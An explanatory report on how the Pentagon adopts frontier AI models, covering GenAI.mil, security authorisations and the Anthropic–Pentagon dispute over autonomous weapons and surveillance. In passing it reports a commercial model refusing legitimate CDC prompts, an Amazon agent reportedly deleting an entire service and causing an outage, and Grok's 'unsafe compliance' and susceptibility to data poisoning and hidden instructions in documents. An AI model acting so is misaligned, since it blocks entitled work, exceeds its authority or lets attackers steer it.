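# The Pentagon's partnerships with frontier AI labs, and the question of where their models are ready to be used

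## How a commercial AI model reaches the Pentagon, and what "ready" means

The US Department of Defense buys general-purpose AI models from a few companies and uses them for military work. The department, usually known as the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Its suppliers include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which the industry calls frontier labs because they train the most capable models. Pentagon staff use the models to draft documents, analyse intelligence, plan operations and, inside targeting software, prepare strikes. The labs developed the technology for programmers, office workers and consumers, so somebody has to judge whether a model is good enough for each military task.

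Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over that judgement in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of sensitive systems on the ground that someone could use its products to subvert them. Anthropic sued and won most of its claims in August 2026. The ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), is one of the fullest public accounts of how a commercial model entered military use.

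### What a language model does, and how it fails

Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are all large language models. Each is a very large set of numbers that turns one piece of text into another. To train a model, a lab runs enormous quantities of text through it and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training makes it more likely to give answers that people rate as useful and less likely to give ones the lab considers harmful. Training also gives the model skills that nobody programmed, such as summarising a report or writing software.

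The same method explains why a language model fails differently from an ordinary program. An engineer can usually trace a program's failure to a faulty line of code, but a model has no such line, so a lab learns how it behaves mainly by trying it on many inputs and counting the errors. Suppose a model summarises 990 of 1,000 test reports correctly. That is good evidence of how it will handle similar reports, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle a report from a new war, or one that an adversary wrote to mislead it.

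Wrong answers are also hard to spot, because models state invented facts, called hallucinations, in the same confident prose as real ones. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) described the models as better at coherence than at accuracy. Models have become far more accurate since then, but a reader who sees an error only once a month is less likely to be looking for one.

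After an update on 7 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in some responses, as AFP reported in *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot* (2025). The Pentagon announced its contract with xAI a week later. The responses came from the public chatbot, and a government version might have behaved differently. But the problem arose with an update, so test results for the previous version would have been a poor guide to it.

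A bigger change comes when a lab or its customer gives the model tools and lets it work as an agent. The model can then issue commands, for example to search a database, run code or send a message. The surrounding software carries out each command, returns the result to the model and repeats the process until the task is finished. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* contrasts a chatbot that can plan a holiday with an agent that can book the hotel using the traveller's credit card.

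An agent can act on a mistake before anyone reads it. Mistakes also accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes a 50-step task without an error only about 61 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). Real agents catch and repair some of their own errors, so this figure is a rough guide. The district court in the Anthropic case recorded that the risk of mistaken judgements rises when a model acts with little or no supervision, and neither side disputed this.

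### From the lab to a classified network

A lab may first prepare a separate version of its model for government. Anthropic's version is Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. According to Anthropic, these models refuse less often when given classified material and better understand intelligence and defence documents.

Next, somebody has to run the model on computers the government trusts. This is usually a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, and a defence contractor often adds its own software on top. Anthropic took this route with Claude. In June 2024 it made two of its models available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. That November, Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis company and large defence contractor, announced that Claude would also run inside Palantir's AI platform, again on Amazon's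 cloud. A military user of Claude could therefore be Palantir's customer, using Anthropic's model on Amazon's machines.

OpenAI's models reached the Pentagon through Microsoft. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) noted that the government had approved Microsoft's OpenAI-based services for use at the highest classification level. Google can host its models on its own cloud. xAI was behind the others. In July 2025 it promised models in classified environments "soon" (xAI, 2025).

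Before any of these services can handle government data, officials must authorise it for data of a given sensitivity. Civilian agencies use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which grades cloud services as Low, Moderate or High by the harm a breach would do. The Pentagon adds its own scale of Impact Levels.

| Authorisation | Data it covers |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | Unclassified federal data whose loss or exposure would do severe harm |
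| Impact Level 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the law protects, such as medical records |
| Impact Level 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems |
| Impact Level 6 | Classified information up to secret |
| Top Secret | Classified information above secret, outside the Impact Level scale |

At the upper levels, the data sits on classified networks, which the government keeps separate from the public internet. Claude received authorisation for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Palantir and Amazon already held Impact Level 6 authorisation for their own systems when they adopted Claude. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) lists both Impact Level 6 and Top Secret authorisation for Google's isolated cloud.

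These approvals apply to a hosted product, so the same lab's models can have different approvals depending on where they run. OpenAI's compliance page for government buyers lists a version of ChatGPT as approved only up to FedRAMP Moderate, but lists access to its models through Amazon's government cloud as approved up to FedRAMP High and Impact Level 5. The Pentagon also checks the company itself. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

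These checks are all about security, meaning who can read the data, who can tamper with the system and whether the supplier can keep information secret. A model that misreads one intelligence report in ten could pass them all if it ran on a well-guarded server.

Service members mostly use a commercial AI model through other software. CDAO (2025), an announcement by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which buys AI tools and spreads their use, named several of these channels. One was an Army workspace run on Ask Sage's software and open to the combatant commands and the Joint Staff. Others were Advana, the Pentagon's data-analysis platform, and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for managing intelligence and targets. GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform for everyday staff work, followed in December 2025. Contractors also build Claude into their own products.

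By this point the lab can see very little of how its model is used. On the commercial Claude, Anthropic runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a reduced version that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. That leaves the usage policy, the contract terms on what a customer may not do with the model. The district court called the policy a purely contractual limit for the Pentagon's work, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

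### How the labs loosened their military bans

Usage policies matter that much partly because of a dispute that predates language models. In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Castelino (2018) noted in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that the technology could improve the targeting of drone strikes. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract and about a dozen resigned. The Intercept (2018) reported a second letter, from over 700 academics. On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud division told staff there would be no follow-on contract.

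Google then published AI principles that ruled out surveillance that violates international norms and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. It said it would continue military work in cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. The employees had written in their letter that Google should not be in the business of war. They objected to the purpose of the work, so better software would not have resolved their objection.

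OpenAI was the first of the labs to relax its rules on military use in the language-model era. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy barred "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy kept the ban on weapons but dropped "military and warfare". A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity tools. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about military risks, objected that the new policy emphasized legality over safety. She argued that much of warfare is lawful and that the models were still inaccurate.

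Two months earlier, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks had said that most AI products on offer were not yet technically mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. In October, OpenAI (2024) set out a procedure for two internal teams to review each proposed national security use. It kept its bans on harming people and developing weapons.

In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, including warning of possible military action. Its bans on designing or using weapons, on censorship and on malicious cyber operations still applied to those agencies. Under *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, Anthropic itself judges whether the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate for such an exception.

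The exceptions then grew. That October, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) cited an unnamed source who described a plan to let government customers run cyber operations with a human in the loop and receive recommendations about foreign intelligence, which Claude could previously only analyse. The plan also included war-game scenarios, training material and test environments for exploring future uses. The source said Anthropic was responding to better capability and reliability across the industry. Anthropic did not comment, so only one person's account supports that motive, but by January 2026 the policy for Pentagon users did permit offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

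On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 AI principles and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue. AFP, in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), noted that the change came weeks after the company's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) treated it as a retreat from the company's own principles. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the new principles, Google justified the change by arguing that AI had become a general-purpose technology, and that democracies should lead in a global competition and use AI to support national security. It promised to weigh benefits against risks and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law.

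None of these announcements included test results for a military task. Apart from the reliability argument in the Axios account, the reasons the labs gave concerned their missions, the law and rivalry between states.

### The 2025 agreements

With the bans relaxed, the Pentagon could buy from the labs directly. The CDAO made its first award to OpenAI in June 2025 and announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. Each of the four contracts is worth up to $200 million over two years. They are prototype "other transaction agreements", a type of contract that Congress created for research and trials and exempted from most ordinary procurement rules.

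The $200 million is a ceiling. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998, about one per cent of that, to each of the July agreements at signing, according to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). (The notice lists the third recipient as AIQ Phase LLC, presumably the entity through which xAI contracts.) The notice gives an estimated completion date of July 2026, one year later, but Anthropic said its agreement was for two years.

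Later procurement records fit the longer period. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* lists July 2027 as the end date of Google's award. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* shows that the end date of OpenAI's award has moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and that its potential value had grown by one dollar as of March 2026. The Pentagon can also pay for models through cloud providers and contractors such as Palantir, so the value of these awards does not measure how much it uses the models.

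The contract notice covers prototypes "across warfighting and enterprise domains", where enterprise means the office side of the organisation, and the CDAO stressed agents. OpenAI (2025) described its award in milder terms, as help with administrative work such as health care for service members and their families, data on purchases and cyber defence, all subject to its usage policies. One contract can therefore cover both purchasing data and a warfighting prototype, even though correcting an error in one is very different from correcting an error in the other.

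Critics asked what evidence supported the awards. In *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited Grok's record of misinformation and antisemitic posts. In comments carried by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf argued that independent assessment of a supplier's claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and that wide commercial use is no substitute.

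The Pentagon argues that commercial products arrive sooner and that building prototypes helps it find out what works. Its Task Force Lima also studied generative AI for almost 18 months before endorsing further investment. Khlaaf accepted that some experiments can go ahead without formal testing, but not those aimed at what the announcement called "critical national security challenges". Her objection is strongest once a prototype enters daily use. The public notice contains no performance standard that a prototype must meet before then, although the agreements may.

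### What "ready" means

Anthropic's usage policy is meant to exclude applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". In this report, a model is ready for a use when there is evidence that it does a specific task reliably enough under specific conditions, given the harm an error would do. It therefore makes little sense to call a model ready for the military in general.

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Caution about disease questions may suit a product open to anyone, but it hindered legitimate work at the CDC. Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement to fit the agency's mission. The government later cited the episode against Anthropic in court, though the district court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice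 or even negligence.

The expected harm from one use of a model is roughly the chance of an error, times the chance that nobody catches it, times the damage it does. If a model errs once in 100 uses and its reviewer misses one error in ten, one use in 1,000 ends in an uncaught mistake. That hardly matters for a draft memo, but among 2,000 proposed targets it means two wrong ones, or ten if tired reviewers miss half the errors. Reviewers do become less reliable, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias.

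Human analysts also make mistakes, and a delayed answer can lead to deaths, so a model with a known error rate may still be the better choice. To make that case, the Pentagon would need error rates for both the model and the people it assists, measured on the task in question. On Claude's performance, the court record offers only feedback from Anthropic's government customers, which was all positive apart from the dispute over restrictions. That is some evidence that Claude performed well, but it is weaker than measured error rates because satisfied users may not have noticed mistakes.

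The cases that follow include disputes over three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a model performs well enough for a use, whether that use is lawful, and who has the authority to permit it. Khlaaf objected to OpenAI's 2024 policy because a model can still perform badly at a lawful use. Mass surveillance raises a different difficulty, because a more capable model makes it more worrying. Anthropic argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is a concern about performance. But it also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and improving the model's accuracy would not answer that objection.

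The Pentagon based its position on authority. In February 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable, but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He had already ordered that position written into the Pentagon's AI contracts as an "any lawful use" clause. The clause lets the Pentagon choose any use the law allows, but it does not address whether the model can do the job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and not to private companies, but maintained that a lab may decline to supply a product for a task it considers beyond the technology.

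Anthropic and the Pentagon each have part of the knowledge needed to judge performance. In an email to the Pentagon that January, Amodei based Anthropic's proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic trained Claude and had studied those failures, but it could not observe the model in use on a classified network. The Pentagon could, and it also knew the missions and the consequences a mistake would have.

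## GenAI.mil: chatbots for everyday staff work

GenAI.mil is a website where Pentagon staff can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, who use it mainly for paperwork. Most mistakes should do little harm, because someone can correct a clumsy memo.

### From one model to three

The first model on the site was Google's Gemini. Staff learned of it from a pop-up with the line "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop, for its article *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. In a memo that day, Hegseth told every member of the department to work the tool into their routines immediately.

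OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. Claude was also supposed to join, but Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the dispute over Anthropic's restrictions prevented it.

All three models are authorised at Impact Level 5, so staff can enter controlled unclassified information but nothing classified. At launch the Pentagon also told users not to upload personal data. Some users soon began drafting performance reviews and award nominations with the models, although these documents are hard to write without personal data.

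The published differences between the military and public versions mostly concern how data is handled. OpenAI promised in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the Pentagon's data would stay in the government's environment and would not train OpenAI's public or commercial models. According to the Department of War, ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file uploads, shared projects and custom versions that users can set up for repeated tasks.

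OpenAI and the Pentagon began preparing ChatGPT Mil in February and finished at the end of August, about two months later than an OpenAI official had predicted. A former defence official who worked on tests of such systems described the process in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the computing environment. The National Security Agency (NSA) then looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Preparation also includes anticipating users' requests, but the official did not mention any test of whether the answers are right.

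OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they do not want to use the GenAI.mil models for combat, but OpenAI's announcement describes the system as supporting "all lawful uses".

### The warnings about Grok

The Pentagon agreed with xAI in December 2025 to add Grok to GenAI.mil, and the model arrived eight months later. In between, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported, based largely on unnamed sources, that officials in several agencies had objected to Grok.

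In November 2024, the NSA reviewed a group of language models and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude. Under the Biden administration, the CDAO declined to use Grok, partly because xAI had not done enough to test its model by attacking it and to fix the weaknesses. A team at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for civilian agencies, wrote that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Reviewers also found Grok more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated data corrupts what a model relies on.

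The Pentagon's responsible AI team circulated memos about Grok's safety. Its chief, Matthew Johnson, stepped down in February 2026. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. In his own public post, Johnson praised the team and referred to "impossible situations".

Some other officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which helps in war games. A GSA official said the agency evaluated every model rigorously, including xAI's, and a Pentagon spokesman said the department looked forward to deploying Grok.

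The NSA's review was 21 months old when Grok reached GenAI.mil, and labs replace their models often, so the review's findings may no longer apply. The data-poisoning tests were more recent, and they matter more for office work than Grok's offensive posts do, because staff upload documents from outside the Pentagon. A model that complies too readily is probably more likely to follow an instruction hidden in one of those documents.

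In a March letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process, and what the tests covered (Warren, 2026). Her main worry was a separate deal to use Grok on classified systems. The Department of War release announcing Grok's arrival on GenAI.mil cites the Impact Level 5 accreditation but no test results. It also names the supplier as Starshield AI instead of xAI.

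### Counting users

Before GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's laboratories and the military services had set up separate chatbots, with about 80,000 users in total. GenAI.mil passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.

On 12 June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported 1.5 million daily users.

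The 1.5 million figure is very unlikely to be a count of daily users. Three weeks earlier, CDO Magazine (2026) had reported a Pentagon count of 1.3 million users and just over 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user in more than five months, or two a week. The true rate is somewhat higher because many people joined late, but it is still far below daily use by everyone. The 1.5 million is more plausibly the number of people who had tried the platform at least once.

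*GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the total was almost 1.7 million by 2 July. On 31 August the Pentagon said it had "onboarded" over 1.7 million unique users. Totals like these include anyone who logged in once in December and never came back.

On 22 September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million were "power users", who seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Those power users make up roughly 30 per cent of the people who had tried the platform and a sixth of the workforce. Mazol did not explain how the Pentagon identifies a power user.

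Two days later, the headline of *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that figure to a senior official. It conflicts with Mazol's total of 1.7 million, because a site cannot have more users in one week than it has ever had. Mazol may have quoted an old total, since 1.7 million is close to the early July figure, from before ChatGPT and Grok arrived. The weekly figure might also count a person once for each model they used.

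These numbers don't measure the quality of the work, and they are weak evidence even that people find the tool useful, because Hegseth ordered staff to use it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official describes an "edict" to the official's own team that nobody may bring in a product without first running it through AI.

### When paperwork matters

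Much of what people do with GenAI.mil is routine, as the Pentagon suggests, such as writing emails, memos and job descriptions. An infantry corporal who used it to draft standard operating procedures for the whole company told DefenseScoop that the model had covered points the corporal would have missed.

Officials' favourite example is writing reports to Congress. Michael said that a report needing 200 hours of staff time could now take five. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told a conference about a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil for one of these reports and called the result its best in five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000 (Rogelberg, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, 2026). If each one took 200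 hours and AI saved 195 of them, the Pentagon would free up about 273,000 hours, roughly what 130 people work in a year.

But members of Congress use such reports to oversee the Pentagon and set its budget. A wrong figure can do more damage there than in a memo, and a person who spends five hours on the report instead of 200 has fewer chances to notice it.

Some of the other paperwork affects safety. Troops asked DefenseScoop whether they should use the chatbot for the risk assessment before a day on the rifle range, or for a weather analysis before a drone flight. Both documents are routine, but someone could get hurt if either one omits a hazard. One of the most popular uses of the platform's agents is drafting staff estimates, which set out what an operation will require. The expected harm depends on how people use a document, so office work isn't necessarily low-risk.

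Classifying information is an even harder case. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reported that a small deployment would start within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the single reference for the Pentagon's decisions about which information is secret. Historically, only designated officials have made these decisions. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which models ACME uses, and the system may not be connected to GenAI.mil.

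Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that classifying information too low can expose a plan or a capability to an adversary, while classifying it too high can keep it from allies who need it. He also thought most of the information was not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much.

The existing process is bad enough to justify a trial. A public notice in August described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If ACME worked through that backlog and got one page in 10,000 wrong, it would misclassify 14,000 pages. Human reviewers might well do worse, but the pilot can show this only if someone measures both error rates.

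### Complaints, and what counts as an agent

In the first weeks, users disagreed about how good GenAI.mil was. One senior Army official thought Gemini was among the best models the Army had received. Another defence official said people were furious that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, an older military chatbot that the Pentagon was retiring. A reservist who used GenAI.mil to write 60-day training plans found them adequate but generic and lacking in military terminology.

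Several people said they had received no training, although CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) had promised free sessions for all staff. By June 2026 about 50,000 people had signed up for training, roughly three per cent of the users Michael claimed at the time, and there was a waiting list.

GenAI.mil uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question. The CDAO said that connecting Gemini to Google Search in this way "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". In the most specific early complaint, a defence official told DefenseScoop that drawing on web content by default was "catastrophic for accuracy in any context", and that untrained users would not know they could switch it off.

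Both could be partly right, since they are describing different errors. A model that looks things up is less likely to invent a regulation, but it may repeat an outdated version from a website. A curated collection would help with outdated versions. The CDAO has since decided to move one onto the platform, a search tool called GAMECHANGER that covers more than 50,000 defence policy documents. Neither the CDAO nor the official gave an error rate.

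A later complaint seems to directly contradict the official account. In September 2026 an official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model), could not work inside an email inbox, and did not let the official build agents. At home, with a personal Claude subscription, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

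Google launched Agent Designer on GenAI.mil on 10 March. Kelly (2026) described it as a tool that lets any user build an agent in ordinary language. Within five weeks, staff had built more than 103,000 agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026).

The most likely explanation is that the two sides mean different things by "agent". The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* lists examples such as generating an after-action report and turning images into a memo. These agents take in material and return a draft. The official probably wanted one that could read incoming mail, run code and update other systems, which is hard to build without an API. The official may also not have known about Agent Designer.

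The number of agents also overstates how much they are used. Staff had used them 1.1 million times by mid-April, an average of about 11 uses per agent. Popular agents can get thousands of uses a week, so many of the others must have had hardly any.

One advantage of the missing connections is that an agent can only produce a draft, which gives a person the chance to catch its mistakes. Breaking Defense recalled an Amazon agent that reportedly caused a 13-hour outage by deleting an entire software service to rebuild it.

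### Time saved and errors made

The Pentagon does not appear to have published any measurement of how accurate GenAI.mil is, how many errors get past its users or how much time it saves. Officials have offered examples and estimates instead, such as Michael's five-hour report and the CDAO's statement that staff were "cutting many tasks from months to days". It is unclear whether the five hours include checking the draft.

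Glassman said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word. That is a fair point about the total gain, which is spread over many small tasks, but it is less persuasive for a single task. The Pentagon could time a sample of reports from start to finish and have reviewers count the errors without knowing which ones AI had drafted.

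Robert Malpass, a deputy in the CDAO, praised a team that evaluates the safety and reliability of work involving AI. But when Breaking Defense asked about safeguards for agents, another official cited the Impact Level 5 authorisation, which is a security check.

The Pentagon relies on users to check the chatbots' answers for accuracy. Gemini shows them a reminder to check everything it provides, according to Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas. Michael said that written policies set out what staff may do, and that similar rules already apply to web browsers. In practice, each user decides whether the model is ready for a given task.

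Outsiders have little information about GenAI.mil. The Pentagon is exempt from the requirement to submit an inventory of its AI uses, according to a review of generative AI at the Pentagon and 11 other agencies by the GAO, Congress's audit office. By contrast, the General Services Administration (GSA) published an evaluation of its own staff chatbot, which 35 per cent of employees had used at least once in the first five weeks. The evaluation covered use, obstacles and training needs, but not the accuracy of the chatbot's answers.

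## Anthropic's two restrictions and the argument from reliability

The fight over Claude's usage policy began in September 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked that it and its contractors and subcontractors be allowed to use every version of the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

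According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a filing in one of its two lawsuits, the Pentagon had accepted both restrictions when it began using Claude Gov and had not objected to them since. But the official in charge had changed. Michael, the chief technology officer, took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and started reviewing Anthropic's contracts, some of which dated from the Biden administration. He wanted terms that were "rational relative to our mission set", as Fine Day Radio quoted him.

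The restrictions still allowed many uses. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) supported lawful foreign intelligence work and called partially autonomous weapons, such as those in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy. It objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Neither restriction would stop an officer from using Claude's analysis to choose a target, as long as a person made the decision to attack.

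### The January strategy memo

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. On 9 January, Hegseth turned the Pentagon's demand into general policy by signing an AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026). In it, he gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put the "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

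Defense One (2026) interpreted the clause to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general, so a strike by an AI system would face no higher standard than any other strike.

Much of the memo is about speed. Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion". He listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend.) In the public part of the memo, he required measurements of deployment speed, usage, mission impact and objectivity, but not of error rates.

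It is reasonable to want new models approved quickly. A newer model is often more reliable than the one it replaces, so slow approval can leave troops with the less reliable one, and an adversary might not wait. But 30 days is a short time to test a model on many different military tasks.

One of the memo's seven priority projects, Agent Network, covers AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth described the agents' role as decision support, so the project would not necessarily have broken Anthropic's restriction on weapons. But it shows that the Pentagon wanted to use frontier models close to the point where such a restriction would apply.

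### From emails to an ultimatum

In January Michael wrote to Amodei after several weeks of silence, hoping Anthropic had moved closer to the Pentagon's view. Amodei replied on 15 January, explaining his proposed guardrails in detail. Michael called them "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also refused to treat defensive weapons differently from offensive ones, and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles".

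By then the two sides were also arguing in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading labs to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes" and was considering a break with Anthropic.

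Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

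Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two restrictions had not delayed the military's adoption of Claude, and he promised to keep the model available during any move to another supplier. According to The Next Web's account of the emails, he told Michael at about the same time that the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

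The Decoder reported that Michael tried one last time to reach Amodei by phone just before the deadline on 27 February and was told that Amodei was with his leadership team and needed more time. Hegseth announced the designation that afternoon, but the negotiation continued. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the formal designation later that day, in a letter dated 3 March.

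The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that email hard to reconcile with Michael's description two days earlier of a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. If Michael meant what he wrote in the email, the two drafts were also much closer than either side's public statements suggested.

### The case for waiting

Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons has four steps:

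1. Current frontier models sometimes fail in ways that nobody can predict well, especially in unfamiliar situations.
2. If a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person, such a failure can kill troops or civilians, and nobody can undo it.
3. The company that trained and tested a model knows more than its customers do about how it fails.
4. So this use should wait until there is evidence that the model is reliable enough, and the company's view that such evidence is missing deserves weight.

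The argument's first step, that AI models are unpredictable, is the least controversial. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), Amodei described "a basic unpredictability" in the models that researchers have not solved. A source close to Anthropic said in ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* that models behave unpredictably in novel scenarios, and that in a weapon this could cause "friendly fire, mission failure or unintended escalation". War constantly produces novel scenarios, partly because each side tries to surprise the other.

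Still, this is a general claim about language models. Anthropic told the court that it had based its view on Claude's training and testing, but neither Amodei's public statement nor the court's summary of his emails gives a test result, so a reader cannot tell how often Claude would pick the wrong target or how much it would have to improve.

The second step needs a comparison, because holding fire can also get people killed. Anthropic accepted this in the case of missile defence. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, quoted a company spokesman who said that every draft Anthropic proposed would have allowed "missile defense and similar uses". Claude is no more predictable when the target is a missile, but an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to act, and shooting at one by mistake will usually do less harm than shooting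 at a person by mistake. Anthropic therefore objected to removing the human from most lethal uses because the likely harm was still too great, not because it required a model that never fails.

Soldiers also shoot the wrong people, so the same comparison should apply to them. Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement that professional troops "exhibit every day". He may well be right, but this too is an empirical claim, and he gave no figures for the troops or the model.

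If the argument is sound, the restriction should end when the evidence changes. Amodei accepted this, writing that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable. He said the Pentagon had not accepted the offer, but he did not say why.

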